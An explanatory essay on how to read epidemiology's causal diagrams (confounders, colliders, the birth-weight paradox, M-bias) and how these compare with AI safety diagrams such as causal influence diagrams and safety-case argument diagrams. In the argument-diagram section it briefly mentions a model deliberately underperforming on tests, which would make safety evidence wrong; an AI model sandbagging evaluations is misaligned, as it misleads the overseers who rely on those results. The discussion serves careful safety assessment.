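# Lessons from epidemiology's causal diagrams for diagrams of AI safety

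## How causal diagrams and safety diagrams are read

A causal diagram shows what someone believes causes what. Names or letters stand for variables, and one-way arrows run from causes to their effects. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have used these diagrams since the 1990s. They often have to work from records of how people lived because they can't, for example, assign a thousand people to drink heavily for twenty years. A diagram helps them decide which other differences between drinkers and non-drinkers to adjust for.

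AI safety researchers also draw diagrams, which are of two kinds. One is a causal diagram with extra symbols for an AI system's decisions and goals. The other lays out an argument that a system is safe, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two can look similar, but they have to be read differently.

### Three variables

Feeney, Hartwig and Davies (2025), in *How to use directed acyclic graphs*, a guide for clinical researchers, take the question of whether heavy drinking causes death. Their simplest diagram has three variables, or nodes: heavy alcohol use (the exposure, meaning the possible cause under study), death (the outcome) and socioeconomic position. Three arrows join them:

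- socioeconomic position → heavy alcohol use
- socioeconomic position → death
- heavy alcohol use → death

An arrow in a causal diagram means that intervening to change the variable at its tail would change the variable at its head for at least one person in the population. It doesn't show the size or direction of that change. Arrows never form a loop, because a cause comes before its effect, so the diagram is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. When two things affect each other over time, as drinking and ill health might, the usual solution is to split each into separate variables by date (drinking in 2020, health in 2021, drinking in 2022).

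A path is any route between two nodes along the arrows, whichever way they point. Here two paths connect drinking with death. The first, the arrow from drinking to death, is a causal path and is what the researcher wants to measure. The second runs backwards from drinking to socioeconomic position and then forwards to death. Socioeconomic position is a confounder, a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. If poorer people drink more and die younger for other reasons, drinkers will die younger than non-drinkers even if alcohol is harmless.

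Epidemiologists call a path open if it transmits an association and closed if it doesn't. The confounding path is open until the researcher closes it by adjusting for socioeconomic position, which in the simplest case means comparing drinkers with non-drinkers of the same position.

Adjusting for every available variable would be a mistake, though. Suppose heavy drinking leads people to eat more fast food, which also shortens lives. Fast food is then a mediator, a variable on a causal path from exposure to outcome, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect. This matters if the estimand, the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate, is the total effect of drinking on death.

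Or suppose the study enrols only people aged 65 and over. Heavy drinkers may be less likely to join, and people who have already died can't join. Drinking and death both have arrows into "selection into the study", which makes selection a collider, a variable that two others cause. A path through a collider is closed until someone adjusts for the collider. Analysing only the people who enrolled adjusts for selection, so researchers may open the path without noticing.

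| Middle variable | Path | Before adjusting for it | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | drinking ← socioeconomic position → death | open | closed |
| Mediator | drinking → fast food → death | open | closed |
| Collider | drinking → selection ← death | closed | open |

Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, gives one more rule: adjusting for an effect of a collider also opens the path.

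### Reading off an adjustment set

An adjustment set is the group of variables a researcher must hold fixed to estimate a given effect, assuming the diagram is right. It has to close every non-causal path from exposure to outcome and leave the causal paths open. In the three-variable diagram, the set contains only socioeconomic position.

Small changes to the diagram can change which variables a study needs to adjust for. In a second version, Feeney and colleagues let socioeconomic position affect death only through having a sedentary job. Adjusting for either variable is then enough, because both lie on the only confounding path, so a team without data on socioeconomic position can adjust for sedentary jobs instead. In a third version, they return to the original diagram and add diet quality, an unmeasured cause of both drinking and death. The study must then adjust for both diet and socioeconomic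 position, which is better to learn before collecting the data, while the team can still plan to measure diet.

With a few more variables, reading by eye starts to fail. The standard demonstration comes from the paper that introduced many epidemiologists to the method. Greenland, Pearl and Robins (1999), in *Causal Diagrams for Epidemiologic Research*, imagine a study of whether antihistamines affect asthma in first-grade schoolchildren. There are three other variables: air pollution, the child's sex, and bronchial reactivity (roughly, how easily the airways tighten). The diagram has seven arrows:

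- pollution → reactivity, and pollution → antihistamines
- sex → reactivity, and sex → asthma
- reactivity → antihistamines, and reactivity → asthma
- antihistamines → asthma

They showed this diagram to colleagues and students and asked for the smallest set of variables that would remove the bias. By far the most common answer was reactivity alone. That seems reasonable because reactivity is a confounder and also sits between pollution and asthma and between sex and antihistamines, so adjusting for it should deal with all three.

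It doesn't, because reactivity is also a collider: pollution and sex both cause it. Greenland and colleagues work through an invented population of 4,000, half of them exposed to high pollution and half of them boys, with no connection between the two. High pollution adds 40 percentage points to the risk of reactive airways, and being a boy adds 20. Sorting the children by reactivity gives this:

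| | Boys | Girls | Share who are boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive, high pollution | 800 | 600 | 57% |
| Reactive, low pollution | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| Not reactive, high pollution | 200 | 400 | 33% |
| Not reactive, low pollution | 600 | 800 | 43% |

Among all 4,000 children, boys make up half of each pollution group, but within each level of reactivity they make up a smaller share where pollution is high. This is because a child who has reactive airways despite breathing clean air is more likely to have another cause of reactivity, such as being a boy. Adjusting for reactivity therefore makes pollution and sex associated, which opens a new path from antihistamines back to pollution, then to sex and on to asthma. To block it, the researcher has to adjust for either pollution or sex as well as reactivity.

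There is a mechanical check, the back-door test, that catches this. It takes its name from back-door paths, the ones that begin with an arrow pointing into the exposure. The proposed set must contain no effects of the exposure or the outcome. Then:

1. Erase every arrow that leaves the exposure.
2. Draw a plain line between any two variables that share an effect, if that effect (or something further downstream of it) is in the proposed set.
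3. Look for an open path from exposure to outcome that avoids the set. If there is none, the set is sufficient.

When the set contains only reactivity, step 2 adds a line between pollution and sex, and step 3 reveals the route through them. Once pollution is added to the set, every remaining route passes through a variable in the set.

Greenland and colleagues suspect that trained people get this wrong because their intuition comes from experiments. An experimenter who physically holds reactivity constant cuts the arrows into it, so pollution and sex no longer affect it. But an epidemiologist who sorts children by reactivity after the fact leaves those arrows in place.

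### What a missing arrow asserts

In a causal diagram, a missing arrow is a stronger assumption than a drawn one, though a newcomer would probably guess the opposite. Leaving two variables unjoined means assuming that neither directly causes the other at all. Drawing an arrow between them allows for a positive or negative effect of any size, including a tiny one.

The asthma diagram has five variables, which make ten pairs. Seven pairs have arrows. The three without arrows are pollution–sex, pollution–asthma and sex–antihistamines. Leaving out the pollution–asthma arrow means assuming that pollution causes asthma only through reactive airways and antihistamine use, which a lung specialist might well dispute.

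A causal diagram with *n* variables can have at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 arrows. The variables can be ordered so that arrows only run from earlier to later, which means the first can send arrows to *n* − 1 others, the second to *n* − 2, and so on down to zero. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviewed health studies that used these diagrams. Among the 144 that made one available, the median number of nodes was 12 and the median number of arrows was 29, though no single diagram need have both. Twelve nodes allow 66 arrows, so someone who draws 29 is also claiming that the other 37 direct effects don't exist, usually after much less thought than went into the arrows they drew. Tennant and colleagues therefore recommend starting with an arrow between every pair of variables and justifying each one left out.

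A missing arrow rules out only a direct effect. In the asthma diagram, pollution has no arrow to asthma but still affects it through other variables, so Tennant and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they write that leaving out an arrow implies no causal effect whatever. As Greenland and colleagues explain, an effect is direct only relative to the variables in the diagram. Antihistamines presumably act on asthma through a chain of biological steps, but the diagram omits those steps and shows a single arrow.

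Leaving a variable out of a causal diagram also amounts to assuming, as Feeney and colleagues put it, that it has no direct effect on any two of the variables already in the diagram. Counting arrows doesn't reveal what is omitted within a super-node, which is one node that stands for several variables. If "socioeconomic position" stands for income, schooling and occupation together, a reader can't see what the diagram's author assumed about how those three relate.

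A diagram with every possible arrow is of limited use, because only missing arrows give a diagram consequences that data can contradict. In the asthma example, pollution and sex should be unrelated across all the children, and sex and antihistamine use should be unrelated among children with the same pollution exposure and the same reactivity. Each of these is an implied independence, a statement derived from missing arrows that two variables are unrelated once certain others, if any, are held fixed.

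### What the 1999 paper promised

Path analysis, a statistical method dating from the 1920s, used arrows to represent causes, but it also relied on assumptions such as linear relationships. Researchers in expert systems and robotics then developed formal rules that needed no such assumptions. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) set out a general theory for statisticians, and Pearl's 1999 paper with Greenland and Robins introduced it to epidemiologists.

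According to the paper, causal diagrams help researchers plan which data to collect and how to analyse them, communicate results, and avoid mistakes in choosing confounders. The asthma quiz is a good argument for the claim about confounders. For communication, the paper's argument is that a diagram can express some things everybody knows but an ordinary regression model can't express, such as that air pollution doesn't change a child's sex.

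The back-door test needs no numbers, so a team can use it to plan before collecting any data. A post hoc diagram is one drawn or altered after the analysis or decision it is presented as guiding. It can still show readers what the team believes, but it can't have guided that analysis or decision.

Greenland and colleagues also acknowledged that diagrams convey assumptions and show what follows from them, but can't establish that the assumptions are true. Nor does a diagram show how large a bias is, so it can't settle whether an unmeasured confounder is a minor problem or a serious one. They argued mathematically, with worked examples, and offered no evidence that researchers who draw diagrams get better estimates. More than twenty years later, Tennant and colleagues still described that benefit as contested, but thought the gain in transparency was much harder to dispute. That gain requires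 researchers to draw their diagrams carefully and publish them, which they often don't do.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal diagram with added nodes for an agent's decisions and for what it is assumed to maximise. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, used CIDs at the AI company DeepMind to compare proposals for building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can exceed human performance on a wide range of cognitive tasks. The notation adds three things:

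- A square is a decision node, something the agent chooses.
- A diamond is a utility node, something the agent is assumed to want more of.
- A dotted arrow into a square is an information link. The agent can base that decision only on nodes with a dotted arrow into it.

Their starting example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In a diagram of one step for a cleaning robot, the state of the room now has a dotted arrow to the robot's action, because the robot can see the room. The current state and the action both have solid arrows to the next state, which has a solid arrow to the reward. A reader can trace the arrows from the action (a square) to the reward (a diamond) and see that the robot could earn its reward by changing the room.

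The solid arrows mean the same thing as in epidemiology. Everitt and colleagues require a directed path from one node to another exactly when an outside intervention on the first could affect the second. "State" is about as large as a super-node can be, since it covers everything relevant about the room. Everitt and colleagues leave it to the modeller to merge or split variables, balancing detail against the big picture.

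Information links, drawn as dotted arrows, are less strictly defined. Everitt and colleagues leave out the dotted arrows from earlier states because a robot that already knows how its world works gains nothing from remembering those states, but they add that including the arrows would also be fair. So a missing dotted arrow can mean that the agent can't see something or that it has no use for it, and a reader can't tell which from the diagram alone.

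The diamond also rests on an assumption that has no counterpart in the asthma example. A system may receive no rewards after training. Everitt and colleagues accept that its utility is then "a kind of fiction", but defend the diamond by arguing that the system still acts as if it were pursuing the reward it had in training. If a system does not act this way, the conclusions about what it will try to do fail, even if every solid arrow is correct.

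### Argument diagrams

The other kind of AI safety diagram belongs to a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Typically the developer writes it, an independent party reviews it, and then it goes to whoever decides on release, perhaps a board or a regulator. The practice comes from other industries. The British nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

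A safety case can run to a great deal of text, so authors often draw its skeleton. That drawing is an argument diagram. One of the two usual notations is Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) finds in recent safety cases for AI. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, use it to argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. A five-box version of one piece of their argument could look like this:

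1. **Claim:** the system is poor at finding security holes in software.
2. **Argument:** performance on a suite of test tasks can stand in for performance in the real world.
3. **Sub-claim:** on that suite, the system scored no higher than an apprentice-level human baseline.
4. **Evidence:** the report of the test results.
5. **Defeater:** the test tasks are unlike the security holes that real attackers look for.

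Box 4 supports box 3, and box 3 supports box 1 through box 2. Claims are statements about the world, vague near the top and specific enough to check near the bottom. An argument, in this narrow sense, is the step from one claim to the next. The step here is a substitution, in which a claim about one thing is used in place of a claim about a similar thing. The other main type is decomposition, which splits a claim into parts. For example, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) starts with the claim that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline, and splits it into three smaller claims.

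Box 5 is a defeater, a stated reason why a claim may fail despite the evidence offered for it. Goemans and colleagues want authors to write defeaters down so that everyone can see how the case could fail. They would also attach to box 2 an explicit side-claim that the test suite is representative, which contradicts the defeater.

The other notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main shapes. Goals (rectangles) are claims, strategies (parallelograms) describe the reasoning step, and solutions (circles) point to evidence. The other three hold context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a box marks a line of argument that the author hasn't developed yet. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE over GSN because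 CAE is visually simpler, but the choice makes little difference to a reader following a case.

Solid arrows in a causal influence diagram mean "causes", while lines in an argument diagram mean "supports". The five boxes show the difference. The low test score supports the claim that the system is bad at finding security holes, but it didn't make the system bad at finding them. If anything, the system's weak ability caused the low score.

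Readers can't tell causal diagrams and safety diagrams apart by their arrowheads or overall shape. In GSN, support arrows run from a claim down to whatever supports it, but in a related standard they run the opposite way, according to a note from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). The GSN standard defines a finished diagram as a directed acyclic graph, which the asthma diagram is too. In GSN, the ban on loops stops a claim from supporting itself.

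A missing line also means something different in an argument diagram. If no line connects two claims, the author hasn't offered either in support of the other, but the claims may still be closely related. For example, a model that underperforms on purpose in one test may do so in the next, and then two separate boxes of evidence would both be wrong. So a reader can't infer from missing lines which claims are independent and test that against data, as one can with the asthma diagram.

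## The birth-weight paradox and bias from selecting on an effect

Smokers' babies weigh less on average than other babies, and small babies are more likely to die. But among small babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers didn't. Epidemiologists call this the birth-weight paradox. It first drew attention in the early 1960s, when tobacco companies were helping to fund disputes over the harms of smoking. Krieger and Davey Smith (2016) point out in *The tale wagged by the DAG* that the pattern makes smoking during pregnancy seem to protect small babies.

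The biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy reported the pattern, and later studies confirmed it. According to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, he found that smokers' babies had higher death rates than non-smokers' babies overall and above about 3,000 grams, but lower death rates among small babies. Researchers have since found similar crossovers when comparing twins with single babies, older mothers with younger ones, and women who have high blood pressure in pregnancy with women who don't. An explanation specific to tobacco would not account for these other cases.

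*The Birth Weight "Paradox" Uncovered?* (Hernández-Díaz, Schisterman and Hernán, 2006) measured the effect in about three million US births from 1991. Low birth weight means under 2,500 grams.

| Babies compared | Death rate of smokers' babies, relative to non-smokers' |
|---|---|
| All | 1.55 |
| All, adjusted for birth weight | 1.05 |
| Low birth weight only | 0.79 |

If birth weight is a mediator, adjusting for it removes some of the harm from the estimate, which would explain part of the drop from 1.55 to 1.05. But removing even all of a harmful effect would only lower the ratio to 1, so this can't explain the 0.79.

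Hernández-Díaz and colleagues explained the rest with a causal diagram. In its simplest form, with birth defects as the other cause of low weight, it has four arrows:

- smoking → birth weight
- smoking → death
- birth defects → birth weight
- birth defects → death

Birth weight is a collider here, so looking only at low-weight babies opens a path from smoking to birth defects and on to death. (There may be a fifth arrow, from birth weight to death, but the argument works with or without it.)

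Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, quote the intuition from a review by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. If a small baby's mother smoked, smoking is probably why the baby is small. If she didn't, there must be another cause, perhaps malnutrition or a birth defect, which are much more dangerous to the baby than smoking.

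### A thousand births in each group

An example with invented numbers shows how large this bias can be. Take 1,000 births to smokers and 1,000 to non-smokers. In each group, 100 babies have a birth defect, so smoking has no effect on defects. Of the babies with a defect, 80% have a low birth weight, whether or not the mother smokes. Among babies without a defect, 20% of smokers' babies and 2% of non-smokers' babies have a low birth weight.

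Smoking adds one percentage point to every baby's risk of death. Among babies with a defect, 31% die if the mother smokes and 30% die if she doesn't. Among babies without a defect, the figures are 2% and 1%.

| | Smokers' babies | Non-smokers' babies |
|---|---|---|
| Low weight, with a defect | 80 | 80 |
| Low weight, no defect | 180 | 18 |
| Expected deaths among low-weight babies | 28.4 | 24.2 |
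| Death rate, low weight | 10.9% | 24.7% |
| Death rate, normal weight | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Death rate, all babies | 4.9% | 3.9% |

Smoking harms every baby in this population, yet the low-weight babies of smokers die at less than half the rate of the low-weight babies of non-smokers. This is because about 82% of the non-smokers' low-weight babies have a defect, compared with 31% of the smokers' (first two rows). Smoking has added 162 low-weight babies without defects to the smokers' group, and most of them will live, which lowers the group's death rate.

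In this example, a baby's chance of dying depends only on the defect and the mother's smoking, not on birth weight, so the reversal comes entirely from the researcher sorting the babies by birth weight.

Two comparisons give the right answer. A researcher who wants the total effect of smoking can compare all the babies, regardless of birth weight, which gives death rates of 4.9% for smokers' babies and 3.9% for non-smokers'. A researcher who has a reason to look at small babies separately must also sort them by defect, which is possible only if the defects were recorded. The rates are then 31% against 30% for small babies with a defect, and 2% against 1% for those without. Collecting better data on other differences between smokers and non-smokers, such as income or age, would not help, because nothing confounds smoking and death in this example.

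### People who volunteer and people who get tested

Joining a study can also be the collider, as in the earlier example of drinking and death. UK Biobank, a health study of British adults, invited about nine million people, and about half a million (5.5%) joined. Fry and colleagues (2017) found in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants With Those of the General Population* that participants were less likely than the general population to smoke or to drink every day, and reported fewer illnesses.

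Suppose someone uses such a cohort to ask whether heavy drinking causes strokes. Heavy drinkers are less likely to join, and so are people in poor health, who are also more likely to have a stroke. The diagram has the same four arrows as before, with drinking in place of smoking, poor health in place of birth defects, joining in place of birth weight, and stroke in place of death.

Invented numbers help again. Of 1,000 light drinkers and 1,000 heavy drinkers, 200 in each group are frail. Among light drinkers, 2% of fit people and 20% of frail people have a stroke, and heavy drinking adds one percentage point to both. In the whole population, then, 6.6% of heavy drinkers have a stroke and 5.6% of light drinkers. Now let people volunteer at these rates:

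| | Fit people who join | Frail people who join | Stroke rate among those who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light drinkers | 10% | 5% | 4.0% |
| Heavy drinkers | 5% | 1% | 3.9% |

The harm no longer shows up in the study. Only 2 of the 42 heavy drinkers who joined are frail, compared with 10 of the 90 light drinkers, so the heavy drinkers in the study are unusually healthy in other respects.

But if 2.5% of the frail heavy drinkers join instead of 1%, the stroke rate among heavy-drinking volunteers becomes 5.0%, and the true difference of one point reappears. Heavy drinking now halves the chance of joining for both fit and frail people, so frail people make up the same share of volunteers in both drinking groups. The diagram is the same in both versions, but the amount of bias from selection, if any, depends on how drinking and frailty combine to affect joining.

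COVID-19 research in early 2020 had a second layer of selection, because tests were scarce and went mostly to health workers and people who were seriously ill. Several early studies reported surprisingly few smokers among COVID-19 patients, which led to speculation that smoking protected against infection. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) warned in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* that samples like these could produce misleading associations of this kind. For instance, smokers might get tested because of a cough caused by smoking, whether or not they had the virus, while non-smokers with a cough bad enough for a test would more often be infected. Smoking would then look protective among tested people even if it had no effect on infection.

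Griffith and colleagues also found that 811 of 2,556 characteristics recorded in UK Biobank were associated with whether a participant had been tested. This bias could therefore enter a study of tested people through hundreds of characteristics, in addition to the factors that influenced who joined the cohort years earlier. These associations don't establish that any particular finding about smoking was wrong.

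### What the drawing added

Epidemiologists didn't need diagrams to think of this explanation. Davey Smith has noted that the epidemiologist Brian MacMahon explained the birth-weight paradox in words in 1965, about forty years before Hernández-Díaz and colleagues drew it. The general idea is older. In 1910 the statistician Karl Pearson and his colleagues reported that parents' alcoholism did no apparent harm to their children's health. The economist A. C. Pigou replied that Pearson's method of selecting his sample could produce that result even if alcoholism harmed children in the general population.

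Still, researchers didn't readily apply these verbal explanations to new problems. Pigou's was specific to Pearson's data, as Krieger and Davey Smith point out, and researchers spent decades explaining similar puzzles one at a time. The argument about birth weight continued for forty years after MacMahon. Krieger and Davey Smith criticise the prominence of causal diagrams in epidemiology, but they grant that drawing a bias as a diagram is an incisive way to apply what was learned about it in one situation to another. Someone who understands the four arrows in the birth-weight diagram can recognise them in a volunteer cohort, even though birth weight and birth defects play no part there.

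A diagram also shows more definitely what a researcher needs to measure. The explanation that "small babies are small for different reasons" is true and helpful, but it doesn't specify this. Daniel and colleagues use their version of the diagram to show that a comparison of low-weight babies has no causal interpretation as long as some unmeasured factor affects both weight and death, even after adjusting for every common cause of smoking and infant death. The researcher can see this without knowing what the factor is, and Daniel and colleagues label it U.

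However, that generality makes the explanation harder to define precisely. Krieger and Davey Smith propose a biological alternative that they consider deeper. They suggest that babies who are small for reasons other than smoking may have suffered much worse damage, such as random genetic accidents around conception. They argue that a diagram can't distinguish this explanation from collider bias because the two have similarly structured diagrams. Daniel and colleagues reply that the two explanations are almost the same, and that genetic accidents are one possibility for U.

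Daniel and colleagues seem right about this. In the worked example above, the 80 non-smokers' babies with defects are the badly damaged babies Krieger and Davey Smith have in mind, and they also bias the comparison. But the diagram's account only requires some U to exist, so it is compatible with many biological explanations. The diagram doesn't show which one is true, and researchers would still have to find that out to learn what might save those babies.

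Pellagra is a better example, from the same exchange, of what drawing a diagram can do. This disease, caused by a lack of vitamin B3, was common in orphanages in the American South in the early twentieth century. Some people blamed infection and others blamed tainted food. Krieger and Davey Smith write that both hypotheses had the same elements, with the arrows in opposite directions, but they didn't draw the diagrams. Daniel and colleagues did, and no arrows needed reversing. Infection wouldn't have sent children to orphanages, but poverty could have led both to infection and to life in an orphanage. In the other hypotheses, life in an orphanage led to pellagra through tainted food, stress or missing vitamins, so a single diagram could include them all.

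But no diagram of the two leading hypotheses would have contained the right answer. Joseph Goldberger had to think of it first, when the idea that something missing from the diet could cause a disease was new. He then tested it on animals and people, including himself. Daniel and colleagues agree that background knowledge has to come before the diagram.

Krieger and Davey Smith list evidence for the arrow from smoking to birth weight from studies with quite different weaknesses. A mother's smoking has a much stronger association with birth weight than a father's does, although the two associations probably share many confounders. Women who smoked in one pregnancy and not in another had, on average, smaller babies after the pregnancy in which they smoked. Higher cigarette taxes in some US states were associated with heavier babies, as were programmes, tested in randomised trials, that helped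 pregnant women to smoke less. These studies are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Researchers can't check the arrows out of U in the same way until someone says what U is.

### Whether the bias is large enough

The first papers to apply diagrams to the paradox generally treated it as solved. Krieger and Davey Smith object that showing a bias could exist does not establish that it does exist and is large enough to explain the data. Daniel and colleagues call this point uncontentious, but say that researchers did go on to examine whether a plausible U would be strong enough.

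In the worked example, smoking raises the risk of low weight tenfold in babies without defects, from 2% to 20%, but the real effect is nearer to a doubling. If the 20% becomes 4% and everything else stays the same, smokers have 116 small babies instead of 260, and 22.0% of them die, compared with 24.7% of non-smokers' small babies. The paradox remains, but the ratio of the two death rates rises from 0.44 to 0.89. The ratio in the 1991 births was 0.79, so under these assumptions, even a hidden cause that affects a tenth of all births and multiplies the risk of death by 30 in non-smokers' babies is not enough to produce the real figure. Other assumptions would close the gap, but they need support from data.

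Doubts of this sort are most developed for the obesity paradox, in which obese people with certain diseases appear to live longer than thinner people with the same disease. The proposed diagram is the same, with obesity and a hidden factor both causing the disease and affecting survival. *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox* calculates how much distortion this could cause and finds that the association usually differs only slightly from the true effect. The distortion could reverse the effect only if the true effect were so small that it hardly mattered, or if the hidden factor were so strong that researchers would probably have noticed it. The paper adds that obesity has a similar protective association in the general population, where nobody has been selected for having a disease.

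The second condition is easier to meet for newborns. A severe birth defect can both stunt a baby's growth and raise its risk of death many times over, and it can easily be missing from birth records. So the doubts about obesity don't automatically apply to birth weight.

Loh and Ananth (2025) pose a more direct challenge in *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* They studied a close variant of the birth-weight paradox, in which pre-eclampsia (a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure) replaces smoking and premature birth replaces low weight. Among premature babies, those whose mothers had pre-eclampsia tend to die less often. The usual explanation is again an unmeasured common cause, in this case of death and premature birth.

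Loh and Ananth used records of 203,990 births at 19 US hospitals between 2002 and 2008 to estimate the direct effect of pre-eclampsia on death, meaning any effect other than through premature birth. The risk ratio was 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71). Taken literally, this ratio means that pre-eclampsia would prevent two in five deaths, apart from its effect on the timing of birth.

They then adjusted for three complications that earlier analyses had left out: the placenta coming away early, poor growth in the womb, and infection of the membranes around the baby. These were good candidates for the missing common causes because they can follow from pre-eclampsia or its treatment and are linked to both premature birth and death, but the protective effect persisted after the adjustment.

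That left causes nobody had measured, and Loh and Ananth worked out how strong one would have to be. For the simplest version of their analysis, the hidden cause multiplies the estimated risk ratio by

(1 + (γ − 1)π₁) / (1 + (γ − 1)π₀)

where γ is the number of times the hidden cause multiplies the risk of death, π₁ is how common it is among births with pre-eclampsia, and π₀ is how common it is among births without. Since the comparison holds premature birth fixed, π₁ and π₀ can differ even if pre-eclampsia and the hidden cause are unrelated in the population.

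Suppose the hidden cause is present in 10% of the births with pre-eclampsia and 30% of the others. If it multiplies the risk of death by six, the formula gives 1.5/2.5, or 0.60, which would exactly account for the apparent protection if pre-eclampsia had no effect. If pre-eclampsia were harmful, with a true risk ratio of 1.2, the hidden cause would have to multiply the risk by 11 to produce the same apparent protection.

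Some birth defects are that deadly, so the standard explanation could still be correct. But the three complications most likely to explain the paradox didn't explain it, and Loh and Ananth conclude that it remains unresolved. They list the smoking version as an example of the same puzzle. Their data can't settle that version, because smoking was only one of the background factors they adjusted for, but it would be rash to consider it resolved based on the diagram.

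Other researchers attribute the paradox to how death rates are calculated. The usual rate for week 30 of pregnancy divides deaths among babies born that week by the number of babies born that week. Supporters of the "fetuses-at-risk" approach divide by the number of pregnancies still under way. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 high-risk and 1,000 low-risk pregnancies reach week 30. That week, the high-risk group has 50 births and 5 deaths, and the low-risk group has 10 births and 2 deaths. The high-risk group has a lower death rate per birth (10% against 20%) but a higher one per pregnancy (0.5% against 0.2%), so the paradox disappears when the rate is calculated per pregnancy.

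*Towards a unified perinatal theory* (2019), which tries to reconcile the two ways of counting, attributes the crossing death rates mainly to births peaking earlier in high-risk pregnancies. It also observes that early births in high-risk groups include a larger share of babies who are not in trouble. This closely resembles the case of the 162 extra small babies in the worked example, although the theory starts from when babies are born and does not require specifying a hidden cause.

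## A mother's diabetes and the arrows left out

In the birth-weight diagram, smoking is one of the causes of the collider. A collider can also be something that happened before the exposure, and then it is easy to mistake for a confounder. The epidemiologist Maria Glymour has taught this with a study of whether low education causes diabetes. The researchers know whether each participant's mother had diabetes, and they have to decide whether to adjust for it. The diagram has four arrows:

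- low childhood income → low education
- low childhood income → mother's diabetes
- genetic risk → mother's diabetes
- genetic risk → participant's diabetes

Childhood income here means the income of the family the participant grew up in, so it can affect the mother. The researchers want to find out whether there is also an arrow from low education to the participant's diabetes.

Under older textbook criteria, the mother's diabetes would count as a confounder. It is associated with the participant's education, because family income affects both, and with the participant's diabetes, because mother and child share genes. It is also not an effect of the participant's education. But Greenland and colleagues showed in 1999 that these criteria can fail when there are several possible confounders, and they fail here. The only non-causal path from the participant's education to the participant's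 diabetes goes through family income, the mother's diabetes and genetic risk. Income and genetic risk both affect the mother's diabetes, which makes it a collider, so the path is closed unless someone adjusts for the mother's diabetes. Epidemiologists call the error that results from adjusting M-bias, because the arrows form a letter M when income and genetic risk are drawn at the top.

For this diagram, then, the right advice is not to adjust for the mother's diabetes. Davey Smith objects that the diagram is incomplete. A mother's blood glucose may affect her child's cognitive development, and with it how far the child gets in school. It may also affect the child's own risk of diabetes. That adds two arrows:

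- mother's diabetes → low education
- mother's diabetes → participant's diabetes

The mother's diabetes is now a confounder as well as a collider. The diagram has six arrows and the same shape as the asthma diagram, with the mother's diabetes in place of reactive airways. The back-door test again calls for adjusting for the variable in that position, here the mother's diabetes, and for either income or genetic risk.

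In *Tutorial on directed acyclic graphs*, Digitale, Martin and Glymour (2021) recommend including relevant variables in a diagram even if nobody can measure them. That is good advice, but it wouldn't necessarily have caught this omission, because the diagram already included the mother's diabetes but was missing two arrows out of it.

The objection depends on timing. If the mother's diabetes began when the participant was thirty, it can't have affected their schooling, but her glucose may have been high during pregnancy, years before a doctor diagnosed anything. "Mother's diabetes" is a super-node if it covers both the glucose and the later diagnosis, and a reader needs to know which one the diagram's author meant to judge whether the two extra arrows are plausible.

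### How large the two errors are

A simple linear model can show how much it matters which diagram is right. Every variable is standardised to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so an arrow of 0.3 means that raising the cause by one standard deviation raises the effect by 0.3 standard deviations. The model treats diabetes as a continuous tendency, not as a yes-or-no diagnosis. Education has no true effect on diabetes in this model, so any estimate other than zero is bias.

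Each arrow gets a letter for its strength:

- *a*: low income → low education
- *b*: low income → mother's diabetes
- *c*: genetic risk → mother's diabetes
- *d*: genetic risk → participant's diabetes
- *e*: mother's diabetes → low education
- *f*: mother's diabetes → participant's diabetes

To get the correlation between two variables, multiply the strengths along each open path between them and add up the results:

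- low education and mother's diabetes: *e* + *ab*
- mother's and participant's diabetes: *f* + *cd*
- low education and participant's diabetes: *ef* + *abf* + *ecd*

The third correlation is also the estimate a researcher gets without adjusting for anything. Adjusting for the mother's diabetes changes the estimate to

(*r*₃ − *r*₁*r*₂) / (1 − *r*₁²)

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the three correlations in the order listed. Most of the terms on the top line cancel, which leaves

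−*abcd* / (1 − (*e* + *ab*)²)

In the four-arrow diagram, *e* and *f* are zero. If the other four arrows are all 0.3, the estimate is exactly zero without adjusting, and −0.0081/0.9919, or about −0.008, after adjusting.

Now let *e* and *f* both be 0.2. The unadjusted estimate is 0.04 + 0.018 + 0.018, or 0.076, and the adjusted estimate is −0.0081/0.9159, or about −0.009.

So adjusting when the four-arrow diagram is true produces a bias of 0.008, while not adjusting when the six-arrow diagram is true produces a bias of 0.076, more than nine times as large. A study would need about 60,000 participants for the smaller bias to be two standard errors from zero, and about 700 for the larger.

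M-bias is small here because it has to pass through four arrows, and multiplying four fractions together gives a very small number. Confounding by the mother's diabetes needs only two. For the same reason, M-bias grows quickly as the arrows get stronger:

| Four original arrows | Two added arrows | Bias without adjusting | Bias after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 0 | −0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.076 | −0.009 |
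| 0.5 | none | 0 | −0.067 |
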